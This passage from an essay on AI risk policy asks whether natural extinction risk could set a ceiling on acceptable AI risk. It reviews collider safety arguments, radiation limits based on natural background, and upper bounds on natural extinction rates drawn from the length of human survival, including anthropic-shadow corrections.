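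Other critics told Kent that such strict limits would stop much human activity. He answered that nobody had tried hard to meet them. He said more theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds on RHIC's risk a great deal.

### How the physicists replied

Kent quotes Álvaro de Rújula, one of the three CERN authors, as telling *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His objection is fair if anyone took the 120 deaths as a forecast, because the product is only the largest number of expected deaths that the bound allows. But that maximum matters when someone offers the bound alone as reassurance, as Dar and colleagues did. They called their bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. If the risk were exactly at their bound,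 the chance of destroying the Earth within that time would be about 63%.

The Brookhaven report conceded more. Its first version, in October 1999, said that cosmic rays gave "ample reassurance" and that bounds of one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After criticism from Kent, the revised version withdrew these assurances, recalculated the bounds as ten times tighter and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Calogero, who compared the two versions, saw the revision as an example of why scientists should discuss such matters openly.

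In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how four capable physicists had made the mistake. They had reasoned that if disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be almost impossible. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster. But if the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, a risk no one would accept, the Moon would have received only about one dangerous strangelet on average. It would have had a 37% chance of receiving none, so its survival would hardly be surprising.

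The correction had little practical effect. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to renew the authorisation. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version in April 2003.

For their remaining defence, Jaffe and colleagues used a theoretical model of how fragments of a collision clump together. They estimated one dangerous strangelet per 10⁴⁶ collisions, or a chance of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ over RHIC's lifetime. That is far below even Kent's strictest limit, but the estimate is so small that the chance of the model being wrong matters much more than the estimate itself.

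One eminent physicist wanted to multiply the probability from theory by the bound from observation. Calogero explained the error with a box that holds one black ball and one white ball. Theory and the record of past draws each give a chance of one half of drawing the black ball. Multiplying the two figures would give one quarter, but the chance is still one half.

### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), needed a new safety argument because its ALICE experiment would collide lead nuclei at about 30 times RHIC's energy, and cosmic rays that energetic are much rarer. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for ALICE, which raises their bound on the risk to roughly one in 10,000 per year. They advised CERN to improve the bound or rely more on theory.

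Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, used results from RHIC to argue that strangelets should be even less likely at the LHC. Measurements at RHIC supported a model in which particles emerge as if from an extremely hot gas. The LHC would be at least as hot and would have fewer surplus protons and neutrons from which to build a strangelet.

The LHC would also collide protons, and the natural record of these collisions is much larger. Ellis and colleagues estimate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy have hit the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has had the equivalent of about a billion programmes. Across all the stars in the visible universe, the total is about 10³¹, and it grows by about 3 × 10¹³ every second.

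The difference in speed remained a problem, because a microscopic black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might stay. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate at once, though nobody has directly observed the process. If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones made by cosmic rays. Neutral ones would have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser, and would either have destroyed those stars long ago or have grown too slowly to matter. Astronomers still see these stars. From this reasoning, Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". They did not make a comparison with asteroids or set an acceptable level of risk.

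Critics have questioned the review process more than the astronomy. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out that the case for safety kept changing: the assurances of 1999 turned out to be substantially mistaken, a 2003 report relied on evaporation, and only the 2008 work added the evidence from dense stars. John Ellis, the first author of the 2008 review, later called the outcome of such reviews a "foregone conclusion". To counter that attitude, Calogero had suggested having a second team of experts try to prove that the experiment is dangerous.

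Each increase in collider energy also requires a new safety analysis. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) analyzed a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*. They used astronomical evidence to rule out the production of stable black holes with an electric charge.

### Nature as evidence and nature as a yardstick

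Cosmic rays cause collisions similar to those in a collider, so they are evidence about how dangerous the collider is. The rate of asteroid impacts can only help people decide how much danger to accept, because asteroids would hit the Earth just as often whether or not strangelets existed.

That decision hardly matters when there is enough evidence of the first kind. Physicists had also worried that a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state and destroy the universe. Jaffe and colleagues updated an earlier count of the cosmic-ray collisions whose effects would have reached the Earth by now. Even when they counted only nuclei as heavy as gold, the chance that RHIC would trigger this was below 2 × 10⁻²⁶. That is lower than every limit Kent considered, so someone who prefers the asteroid test and someone who counts future lives can both accept it. The strangelet bound from supernovae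 was close to the asteroid test but far above the limit derived from radiation policy, so whether it was acceptable depended on which limit was chosen.

AI has no counterpart to cosmic rays. No natural process has built and run advanced AI systems billions of times, so the survival of moons and stars doesn't limit how dangerous AI could be. Developers have a record of earlier models, somewhat as the LHC's reviewers had RHIC's results. But the reviewers could rely on that record because theory and measurement both indicated that strangelets become less likely at higher energies. Hubinger expects AI's danger to grow instead, from little in present models to much more in their successors. An asteroid-based ceiling would give developers a limit to meet, but they would need other evidence that they had met it.

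## Radiation limits based on natural background

Radiation protection has used a natural level as a yardstick for a technology for longer than any other field. Everyone receives a small dose of ionizing radiation, the kind that can damage DNA. It comes from cosmic rays, rocks and soil, radioactive atoms in the body, and radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground. US regulators usually measure the dose in millirem, a unit that accounts for how much harm each type of radiation does. The world average from natural sources is about 238 millirem per year, including 130 from radon. Nuclear power adds to this dose, so its contribution is easy to compare with the natural level.

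### Starr's death rates

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used death statistics to work out how much risk people tolerate from technology. In his *Science* paper, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he assumed that society had already found a rough balance between risks and benefits by trial and error. This method is known as revealed preference. Otway and Cohen note in *Revealed Preferences* (1975) that the alternative is to survey people about their attitudes.

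Disease killed about one in a million Americans per hour, or a little under 1% per year. Starr noticed that most sports carried a similar hourly risk and suggested that people unconsciously use the disease rate as a yardstick. He also estimated that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit. In a letter that apparently accompanied the paper, Starr called it a "tentative attempt" to express accepted risk in terms of past fatalities.

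Starr was writing about individual deaths, which a society can survive. A thousandth of the disease rate is about one in 114,000 per year, a small risk for one person. If the yearly chance of killing everyone were that high, the expected number of deaths would be about 73,000 per year.

*De Minimis Risk* (Whipple, 1987) collects papers from a workshop on risks too small to regulate. In one, Joshua Menkes and R. Scott Frey object to basing limits on risks that people have tolerated in the past, including natural background radiation. They argue that this assumes that whatever exists ought to exist. People may have put up with a risk because they didn't know about it or couldn't avoid it.

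### Adler and Weinberg's 20 millirem

In 1978 the biologist Howard Adler and the physicist Alvin Weinberg, both of Oak Ridge, Tennessee, proposed a limit based on natural radiation. Weinberg restated the argument in *Science and Its Limits* (1986), reasoning that living things have always received natural radiation and have presumably adapted to it. Any harm it does can't be very great, because humanity has survived. Nobody knows, or ever will know, how much harm remains. An addition that is small compared with the background should therefore be acceptable, and at the very least no one could ever detect its effects.

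To define "small" for this argument, Adler suggested using the standard deviation of the natural background, which measures how far individual values typically lie from the average. He and Weinberg compared the average doses from cosmic rays and the ground in different US states, weighted by population. The standard deviation was about 20 millirem per year, or 20% of the mean. They proposed this dose as the most that any member of the public should receive from the entire uranium fuel cycle, from mining to waste disposal.

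A limit based on natural background is appealing because background radiation already varies between regions by more than the proposed limit, and few people would consider radiation when deciding whether to move. Joyce Davis, in Whipple's volume, gives a background of 65 to 70 millirem per year on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts and 125 to 160 on the Colorado plateau. Someone who moves from Florida to Colorado may therefore receive an extra dose of three or four times the proposed limit.

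Humanity's survival is weaker evidence of safety than the argument suggests. Radiation experts commonly assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. On that assumption, Davis calculates that a background of 100 millirem would cause about 2,500 of the roughly 500,000 cancer deaths in the United States each year. She regards this as an upper limit, and the true number may be zero. But a population could lose 2,500 people a year to radiation indefinitely without being in danger of dying out.

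An effect isn't small just because it's hard to detect, either. Curtis Travis and Samantha Richter, also in Whipple's volume, assume 110 fatal cancers per million people who each receive one rem, or 1,000 millirem. At that rate, an extra 20 millirem per year for all 231 million Americans of the early 1980s would have killed about 500 of them each year. No study could have picked out those deaths among hundreds of thousands of other cancer deaths.

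Travis and Richter also checked the 20 millirem figure. Using other data on the same background, they got a standard deviation of 12 millirem, or 9 after allowing for shielding by buildings. Better measurements would therefore cut the limit by about half, although neither the natural background nor nuclear power had changed.

The choice of natural variation matters much more. Paul Milvy of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared Adler and Weinberg's limit with a 1980 proposal based on the yearly variation in US cancer mortality, and the two differed by a factor of 250. With other mortality statistics, Milvy got results up to 1,000 times apart. He suspected that analysts look for a method that produces a limit they already find reasonable, and that the calculation then makes a personal judgement look objective.

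Weinberg wrote that the EPA had used the 20-millirem value as its standard for the fuel cycle. The EPA's limit was actually 25 millirem to the whole body, and the agency issued it in 1977, before Adler and Weinberg's paper appeared. The EPA also used a different method. According to Miller Spangler of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the commission's staff explained that the EPA based its standard on an assessment of the cost and effectiveness of control equipment.

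### Natural standards as a general method

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues examined this kind of reasoning in *Acceptable Risk* (1981), under the name "natural standards". Starr had used recent history as a guide, whereas a natural standard treats the exposure people had while the species evolved as tolerable. The limit need not be zero, since people need traces of some chemicals that are poisonous in larger amounts.

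Fischhoff and colleagues saw it as an advantage that the limit doesn't depend on what one society happened to tolerate and doesn't require anyone to put a price on a life. They thought the method most suitable for harms that are collective, cumulative or irreversible, where learning by trial and error is too dangerous. The method requires that scientists can measure natural exposure, either today or from traces such as those in ancient bones.

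They object that a technology that matches the natural level of exposure doubles the total, just as an AI industry at the natural ceiling would double the extinction risk. They also object that a newly invented chemical has no natural level, so the method, strictly applied, would ban it, however useful or harmless it was. Natural standards also leave out what people gain from a technology and what it would cost to make it safer.

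The method is best suited to collective and irreversible harms such as extinction. But AI resembles the newly invented chemical. A millirem from a reactor has much the same effect on a cell as a millirem from granite, so anyone who knows one effect knows the other. Asteroids and AI share only a possible outcome, so a regulator has no common exposure to measure.

### What regulators did

For many years the US radiation limit for members of the public was 500 millirem per year. Weinberg says regulators got this figure by dividing the limit for radiation workers, 5,000 millirem, by ten. He adds that science can't show that ten is the right factor, and that at most, tradition often supports it.

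In 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, recommended a limit of 100 millirem for the public. It considered estimates of the risk at various doses and the variation in natural background. Excluding radon, natural background varies between places by about as much as the new limit, and the commission thought people could hardly call those differences unacceptable. This is close to Adler and Weinberg's reasoning, but the ICRP used it alongside the risk estimates, not in place of them.

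| Dose | Millirem per year |
|---|---|
| World average background, with radon | 238 |
| World average background, without radon | 108 |
| ICRP limit for the public | 100 |
| EPA limit for the nuclear fuel cycle, whole body | 25 |
| Adler and Weinberg's proposed limit | 20 |
| US design objective for a reactor's airborne releases, whole body | 5 |

The United States adopted the 100-millirem limit in the 1990s. NRC (1996) put the lifetime risk at that dose at 3.5 in 1,000, which is far from negligible. The commission applied the limit separately to each licensed facility or activity, so a person living near several could have received more.

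Because the risk at the limit is substantial, operators must also keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). They must obey the limit whatever it costs, and reduce doses further as long as the benefit justifies the expense. The rule is based on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, so no dose is known to be safe and every reduction should prevent some harm. In May 2025 a US executive order required the NRC to reconsider both the assumption and the ALARA rule.

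Spangler describes how the NRC quantified ALARA in 1975. It multiplied the average dose by the number of people exposed and valued each "person-rem" avoided at $1,000. If a plant gives a million people one millirem each per year, each dose is only 1% of the present limit, but the total is 1,000 person-rem, so the operator should spend up to $1 million per year to prevent it. At the risk estimate Spangler uses, 135 deaths per million person-rem, the NRC valued each death avoided at about $7.4 million.

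Adler and Weinberg's approach instead lets regulators ignore any dose below the threshold. Travis and Richter found that the level of risk at which US agencies acted on cancer-causing chemicals had depended on how many people were at risk. Agencies seldom acted on an individual lifetime risk below about one in 10,000 when few people were at risk, but that level fell to about one in a million when a chemical threatened a population the size of the whole country. Extinction would put everyone at risk, and Travis and Richter concluded that Adler and Weinberg's limit, which corresponds to a lifetime risk of about one in 10,000, was about 100 times too loose for very large populations, though it might suit small ones.

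### Radon in the home

Being natural does not make radiation acceptable. Radon comes from the decay of uranium in the ground and collects in houses, and the EPA advises people to fix their homes if the air contains 4 picocuries of radon per litre or more. That is about three times the average of 1.4 that Travis and Richter report. On their assumptions, a lifetime at 4 picocuries per litre carries a cancer risk of roughly one in 200.

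Public dose limits don't cover radon in homes. According to a review by the US National Academies, the EPA's guidance for protecting the public applies to controlled sources and excludes indoor radon and natural background. No licensee is responsible for the radon in someone's basement. Householders can use an action level to decide when it is worth installing a fan and sealing the floor.

Authorities set these radon levels partly by what people can achieve. The World Health Organization recommends about 2.7 picocuries per litre but allows countries to go up to about 8.1 where local conditions make the lower figure unrealistic. The National Academies likewise describe radiation standards as depending on judgements about which risks are acceptable and which are achievable. Radon and cosmic rays are both natural, but they are treated differently because a homeowner can remove most of the radon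 and nobody can prevent cosmic rays.

Adler and Weinberg's formula also works poorly for radon. Travis and Richter applied it to indoor radon and got an allowance of 1.9 picocuries per litre, with a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 450, roughly 15 times the risk at 20 millirem. The allowance is also larger than the average natural level, which contradicts the premise that the addition should be small compared with natural exposure. The formula allows more added risk where natural exposure varies more, and radon levels vary enormously between houses.

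Whether indoor radon belongs in the natural background is unclear. Davis asks whether it is natural for someone in a cave but man-made for someone in a stone house. She cites an estimate that halving the ventilation of American houses, as people might do to save energy, would double the population's dose from radon. A limit based on a background that included indoor radon would then rise because people had changed how they insulate their homes.

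### What carries over to extinction

Applied to AI, the ALARA rule would require a developer already below the natural ceiling to keep making its systems safer where it reasonably could. An extinction risk of one in a million per year amounts to about 8,300 expected deaths per year. At the NRC's 1975 value of $7.4 million per death, not adjusted for inflation, removing that risk would be worth about $61 billion per year.

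Regulators can also limit added risk to a fraction of an existing risk instead of an equal amount. Adler and Weinberg would have let the nuclear industry add about a fifth of the background they measured. The NRC was stricter in its 1986 safety goals, under which a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of accidental death. If the natural extinction rate is one in a million per year, the same fractions would allow an added risk of one in five million or one in a billion per year.

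The reason Adler and Weinberg gave for their fraction doesn't apply to extinction risk. Denver has more background radiation than Miami, but an asteroid large enough to kill everyone threatens both cities equally. Natural extinction risk doesn't vary from place to place, so there is no local variation from which to calculate a standard deviation. Using the uncertainty in the estimates instead would allow AI to add more risk when astronomers knew less about asteroids.

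A species also cannot adapt to extinction as it may have adapted to radiation. Cells have evolved ways to repair damaged DNA because organisms exposed to radiation survived and had offspring.

Scientists can also study the effects of radiation. Some communities on India's southern coast receive about 1,300 millirem per year, and researchers have compared their health with that of people elsewhere. Davis reports no definitive results, as one would expect if the effect is small, but researchers would have been unlikely to miss a very large effect. Most of what is known about higher doses comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan. When new analyses of their health raised the estimated cancer risk, the ICRP cut its limit for workers from 5,000 millirem per year to an average of 2,000. Kent used radiation policy to derive a much stricter limit for colliders, but he could use only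 its tolerance for expected deaths, because no one can compare a group that went extinct with one that didn't.

Weinberg suggested extending the idea from everyday exposure to rare disasters. He proposed that very large accidents with an estimated probability below about one in a billion per year might count as acts of God, with Congress responsible for compensation above a set amount. That figure happens to match the one in the asteroid test. But Weinberg's rule concerns who pays the victims after an accident, and extinction would leave no one to pay or receive compensation.

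## What 200,000 years of human survival show

The natural extinction rate can't be measured directly, and *Homo sapiens* has never died out, so there are no past cases to count. Researchers could list the known hazards, estimate how often each would kill everyone and add up the results, but the total would leave out undiscovered hazards. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead start from how long humans have survived. Humanity has been exposed to every natural hazard, known or unknown, for all of that time without dying out, so the record puts an upper limit on their combined rate.

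### From survival time to an upper bound

If the yearly extinction rate h is constant, the chance of surviving T years is almost exactly exp(−hT). A constant rate fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set T at 200,000 years, the approximate age of some anatomically modern human fossils from Ethiopia, and calculate the chance of survival at different rates. At one in 14,000 per year, hT is about 14.3, and the chance of survival is about six in ten million. At one in 87,000 per year, hT is about 2.3, and the chance is about one in ten, with any higher rate making survival less likely.

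The calculation also works in reverse. A chosen survival probability p gives an annual extinction rate of h = ln(1/p)/T. If p is one in a million, ln(1/p) is 13.8, and dividing by 200,000 years gives 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or roughly one in 14,000. The paper concludes that the true rate is almost certainly lower than this and, with only modest confidence, that it is below one in 87,000.

Because T is in the denominator, a record ten times as long gives a bound ten times as strict.

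| Start of the record | Years | Rate at which survival has a 1 in 10 chance | Rate at which survival has a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

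Newer fossil evidence mostly lengthens the record. *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* (2022) dates the Ethiopian fossils to at least 233,000 years ago, give or take 22,000. This tightens the two bounds in the first row to about one in 101,000 and one in 17,000. Hominides' *La nouvelle étude du crâne Yunxian 2 repousse les origines d'Homo sapiens* (2025) describes a study of a skull from China suggesting that our species began to emerge more than a million years ago. If so, the near-certain bound would be about one in 72,000. Two million years may also be too short for the genus, since IFLScience's *Oldest Ever Homo Erectus Fossils Dating To 2 Million Years Old* (2026) reports that one of its species already existed by then.

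These bounds are based on how well different rates explain the record, so they don't give the probability that the rate is high. That also depends on what someone believed beforehand, as the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) notes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Someone who began by thinking a rate of one in 87,000 was ten times as plausible as a negligible one should end up thinking the two are about equally plausible. Rejecting the near-certain bound would take much stronger prior beliefs, with starting odds of about a million to one in favour of a rate that high.

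### Which ceilings fit the record

The same formula can test the figures that people have offered for the natural rate.

| Yearly rate | Chance of lasting 200,000 years | Chance of lasting 2 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a billion | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| 1 in a million | 82% | 14% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.8% | 98% |

If the natural extinction risk were one in 10,000 per year, species like ours would last 10,000 years on average. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 20 times that long, and the chance of surviving that long at this rate is exp(−20), about two in a billion. The rate is higher than even the near-certain upper bound on natural risk, so it can't be an estimate of that risk. Someone could still propose it as a limit on the risk AI may add, but they would need an argument other than a comparison with nature.

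The record is much less useful for choosing between one in a million and one in 100 million. Survival for 200,000 years is likely at either rate. Surviving two million years would favour the lower rate by a factor of about seven, which isn't enough to decide between them. The true rate could also be far below both.

Some statisticians produce a single estimate from a record without failures. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses one of their formulas, which divides one by three times the number of failure-free years. For 200,000 years, it gives an annual extinction risk of one in 600,000, close to Ord's figure of about one in a million. But the factor of three is a convention, and a related formula uses 2.5. If the record started with the genus *Homo*, the estimate would drop to one in six million.

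### Survivors looking back

A species can study its own history only if it has survived. Even if natural disasters wiped out nearly every intelligent species, the few survivors would find no extinction in their past and might conclude that they were safe.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate the problem with a supervolcano. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a huge eruption in a given million years, and a 10% chance that humans survive one. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on 50 of them. That leaves 550 planets with people to study the geology, and only 50 of these, or one in 11, have an eruption in their record. A scientist who took one in 11 as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive such an eruption, nobody would ever find one in their planet's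 record, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that would be certain to wipe out humanity.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this could distort their bounds. They add a second waiting time to the model, the time a new human species takes to become able to study its own past. The decisive step might be language, writing or science. They then consider only the species that take this step before going extinct, and ask how likely a 200,000-year record would be among them.

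In the simplest version, the step happens by chance at a constant rate. If the step takes 20,000 years on average, the near-certain bound rises only from 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.3 × 10⁻⁵. If it takes billions of years on average, the near-certain bound rises to 8.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 12,000, and the weaker bound rises from one in 87,000 to about one in 51,000.

The correction stays small because a high extinction rate would leave survivors with a short history. If species typically lasted 1,000 years but usually needed a million to develop science, the few that developed it by luck would have done so within about 1,000 years. They would look back on a history of about that length, not 200,000 years. Even with the largest possible correction in this version, the survival record is about 23 million times less likely at an extinction rate of one in 10,000 per year than at a negligible rate.

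The result changes if science can't develop early in a species' history. In the most extreme version, it always takes a fixed number of years. If that number is 190,000, every species able to study its own survival record has already survived at least that long, however high its extinction risk, so only the last 10,000 of humanity's 200,000 years count as evidence. A species with a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years, so the record no longer rules out that rate. Versions in which science requires a long series of steps, or in which the chance of developing it rises steeply with time, can come close to this.

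Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such rigid timing implausible because chance plays a part in nearly all biological and cultural change. At an annual extinction rate of one in 10,000, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years is about one in 485 million, which they misstate as one in 200 million. Anyone who accepts that much luck should also accept that science might, by luck, have arrived much sooner. They add that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is good evidence that the timing of cultural change varies, but weaker evidence that science could have come within 10,000 years, since the people who made that early art were still far from being able to date fossils.

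Thomas argues that no correction is needed at all. In his view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take it for granted that humans lasted long enough to become observers, and so throw away evidence. A species with a high extinction rate would seldom get that far. The full evidence is that humans have lasted 200,000 years and learned to study their past within that time. Its probability is

exp(−hT) × F

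where F is the chance that a species that survives for T years learns to study its past by then. F doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when one rate is compared with another. The original bounds then hold even if science always takes 190,000 years.

Thomas imagines a Martian whose existence doesn't depend on anything that happens on Earth. She could reasonably treat 200,000 years of human survival as evidence that the extinction rate is low. A human who knows the same facts about Earth has no reason to conclude otherwise just because he is human. Thomas applies the same reasoning to the supervolcano. Survivors tend to find too few eruptions, but their long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel.

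The disagreement is about whether people should count their own existence as evidence. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians learns little about their diet from their age, but would learn a great deal if ten young people picked at random all reached 100. Thomas objects to assuming that humanity is like the centenarians who were sought out. Philosophers still dispute the principles involved, but this affects the ceiling only if science had to come late. Otherwise both sides rule out a risk of one in 10,000 by a wide margin.

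### Other species and mass extinctions

The fossil record of other species is less exposed to survivorship bias, because another mammal's extinction would not have stopped humans from studying it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates of mammal extinction rates that range from about one in 43 million per species per year to one in 560,000 (1.8 extinctions per million species-years). *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of one in 500,000 for vertebrates. All of these rates are well below one in 14,000.

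The highest estimates of mammal extinction rates, however, exceed the genus bound of one in 870,000. A species with the highest mammal rate would have about a 3% chance of lasting two million years. Humans may be safer than most mammals because they live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and are very numerous, although large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with higher risk.

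Another possible reason is that a genus survives as long as any one of its species does. *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals both died out without ending *Homo*. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* notes that extinction rates for genera and families necessarily underestimate the rates for species. The figure of one in 870,000 has this problem because it uses the genus *Homo* to limit the risk to *Homo sapiens*, so it deserves less confidence than the bounds based on our own species.

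Extinct human relatives are a closer comparison. The median species in the human lineage lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk of extinction was constant, those medians imply a yearly risk of about one in 890,000 or one in 1.4 million, respectively. Our own ancestors probably drove some of these species to extinction, so the risk from other natural causes may have been lower.

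Mass extinctions are much rarer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count 18 in the past 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. The five largest averaged one every 108 million years, which happens to be close to Russell's figure of one in 100 million. The known hazards that could plausibly kill everyone are also rarer than the bounds allow. Most species die out from slower causes, such as a changing climate or competition from other species. If modern humans can adapt to those changes, their natural extinction rate may be closer to the frequency of mass extinctions than to the rate for a typical mammal.

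### Disasters that would sterilize the planet

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for a bound that survivorship bias couldn't affect. They considered only catastrophes that permanently sterilize or destroy a planet and aren't caused by humans. Other worlds provide evidence about many of these. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. But other worlds can't provide evidence about whether empty space could tip into a more stable state, which some physicists feared a collider might cause. The destruction would spread at the speed of light, so it would reach observers as soon as they could see it.

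Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation to study this case, which physicists call vacuum decay. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, later than many other habitable planets. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would have stayed intact for so long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier.

Tegmark and Bostrom took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t and multiplied it by exp(−t/τ), where τ is the average time before a catastrophe. This gave the share of observers who would be on a planet that formed as late as Earth. The share drops below 5% if τ is less than 2.5 billion years and below 0.1% if τ is less than 1.1 billion. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. They didn't need to know how long intelligence takes to evolve, because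 that factor is the same for early and late planets and cancels out.

Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the reasoning fails for most catastrophes. An asteroid can't hit a planet before it forms, and once formed, a late planet is as likely as an early one to survive the next few billion years. Earth's formation date is therefore no evidence of how often asteroids destroy planets. The same is true of supernovae, black holes and strangelets. Vacuum decay is different because it would also have prevented later planets from forming. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay.

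They also used their result to put the risk from particle accelerators below one in a trillion per year, assuming that dangerous collisions happen at least 1,000 times as often in nature as in accelerators. Kent replied that the Brookhaven report supported a factor of only ten under its most cautious assumptions. He also disputed their description of one in a trillion as "reassuringly small", given how far it is from established radiation policy.

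Thomas thinks this method is also needlessly complicated. Since no vacuum decay has reached Earth in 13.7 billion years, the ordinary survival formula puts τ above about 4.5 billion years with 95% confidence, a stricter bound than Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion. A simulation of galaxies in *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (2026) gives a much lower rate for some other cosmic dangers. It finds that interactions between stars have been the most likely of these to cause an extinction on an average habitable planet over the past five or six billion years, at a rate of at most about one in 10 trillion per year.

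Tegmark and Bostrom's bound of one in a billion per year is ten times lower than Russell's ceiling, but it can't serve as the natural extinction rate because it covers only sterilization. It doesn't limit how often a disaster could kill every human and leave other life to recover.

### Old hazards and modern civilization

All the survival bounds assume that natural hazards are no more dangerous now than they were for our ancestors. Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, agrees that the hazards have probably changed little over human history. But he argues that people have changed much more, so the survival of ancient foragers is poor evidence about a world that relies on electricity and global trade.

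Solar storms are his clearest example. For most of history, a storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would have harmed almost no one. Today it could damage power networks, pipelines and satellites. Published estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once in 500 years. Civilization also has a much shorter record than the species, so the bound on its annual risk is weaker. Baum dates civilization's beginnings to about 10,000 years ago, which gives a bound of one in 4,300 per year at the one-in-ten level. For an industrial civilization about 200 years old, the same calculation gives one in 87.

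These examples mostly concern collapse. A power failure that ended industrial society would not by itself kill people who can live without electricity. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, people are widely dispersed and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees. Baum accepts that the long human record makes any unsurvivable natural hazard very improbable, and the only such hazard he knows of is a stellar explosion. He thinks collapse may matter almost as much as extinction because survivors might never rebuild. That is a good reason not to apply the survival bounds to existential catastrophe as a whole, but they still mostly hold for extinction.

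Pandemics are the main exception. Baum argues that a deadly disease in prehistory might have killed one isolated group and left no trace, but could now spread worldwide. He concludes that the survival record is consistent with even a high present risk of extinction from natural pandemics. His argument is sound, but it only removes a reason to think the risk is low, without showing that it is high. ÓhÉigeartaigh, who cites both the figure of one in 870,000 and Baum's warning about it, knows of no credible work that describes a plausible route from a natural pandemic to extinction. The disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilize nearly all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds it more plausible that a pandemic could contribute to extinction alongside other factors.

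Snyder-Beattie and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They calculate that modern conditions would have to multiply the natural risk by more than 14 for a natural disease to have a yearly extinction risk above one in 1,000, or by more than 870 if the genus bound is right. Most of the danger would then come from modern conditions, even though the disease was natural.

Nuclear weapons can turn a minor natural event into a much larger danger. Baum cites seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space hit Earth and prompted some kind of military reaction, and he worries that someone could mistake such an impact for a nuclear attack. Our ancestors' survival doesn't limit that risk. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in 1,000 ended in extinction, the risk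 that year was, by his estimate, at least one in 3,000, more than four times the near-certain bound on natural risk.

Baum suggests that it may be best to abandon the distinction between natural and human-made catastrophes. But a ceiling on AI risk based on natural risk needs that distinction to set its baseline. If regulators counted all the harm that a solar storm or a virus could do today, the baseline would rise as people depended more on power grids and air travel, and AI developers could add more risk because society had become more fragile. To prevent this, regulators would have to estimate how dangerous each hazard would be without the weaknesses modern life has created, and the survival of early humans is direct evidence about that.

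## Asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, one by one

The survival record limits natural extinction risk as a whole, but it can't show how much of that risk comes from asteroids and how much from volcanoes or exploding stars. An estimate for a single hazard multiplies two numbers:

yearly extinction risk = f × q

Here f is the yearly chance of the event, and q is the chance that the event would kill everyone. Geologists and astronomers can estimate f from craters, volcanic deposits and telescope surveys. No such event has ever wiped out humanity, so they have very little evidence about q and must rely mostly on judgement. If asteroids of a certain size hit once in 100 million years, the extinction risk is one in 100 million per year when q is 100% and one in 10 billion when q is 1%.

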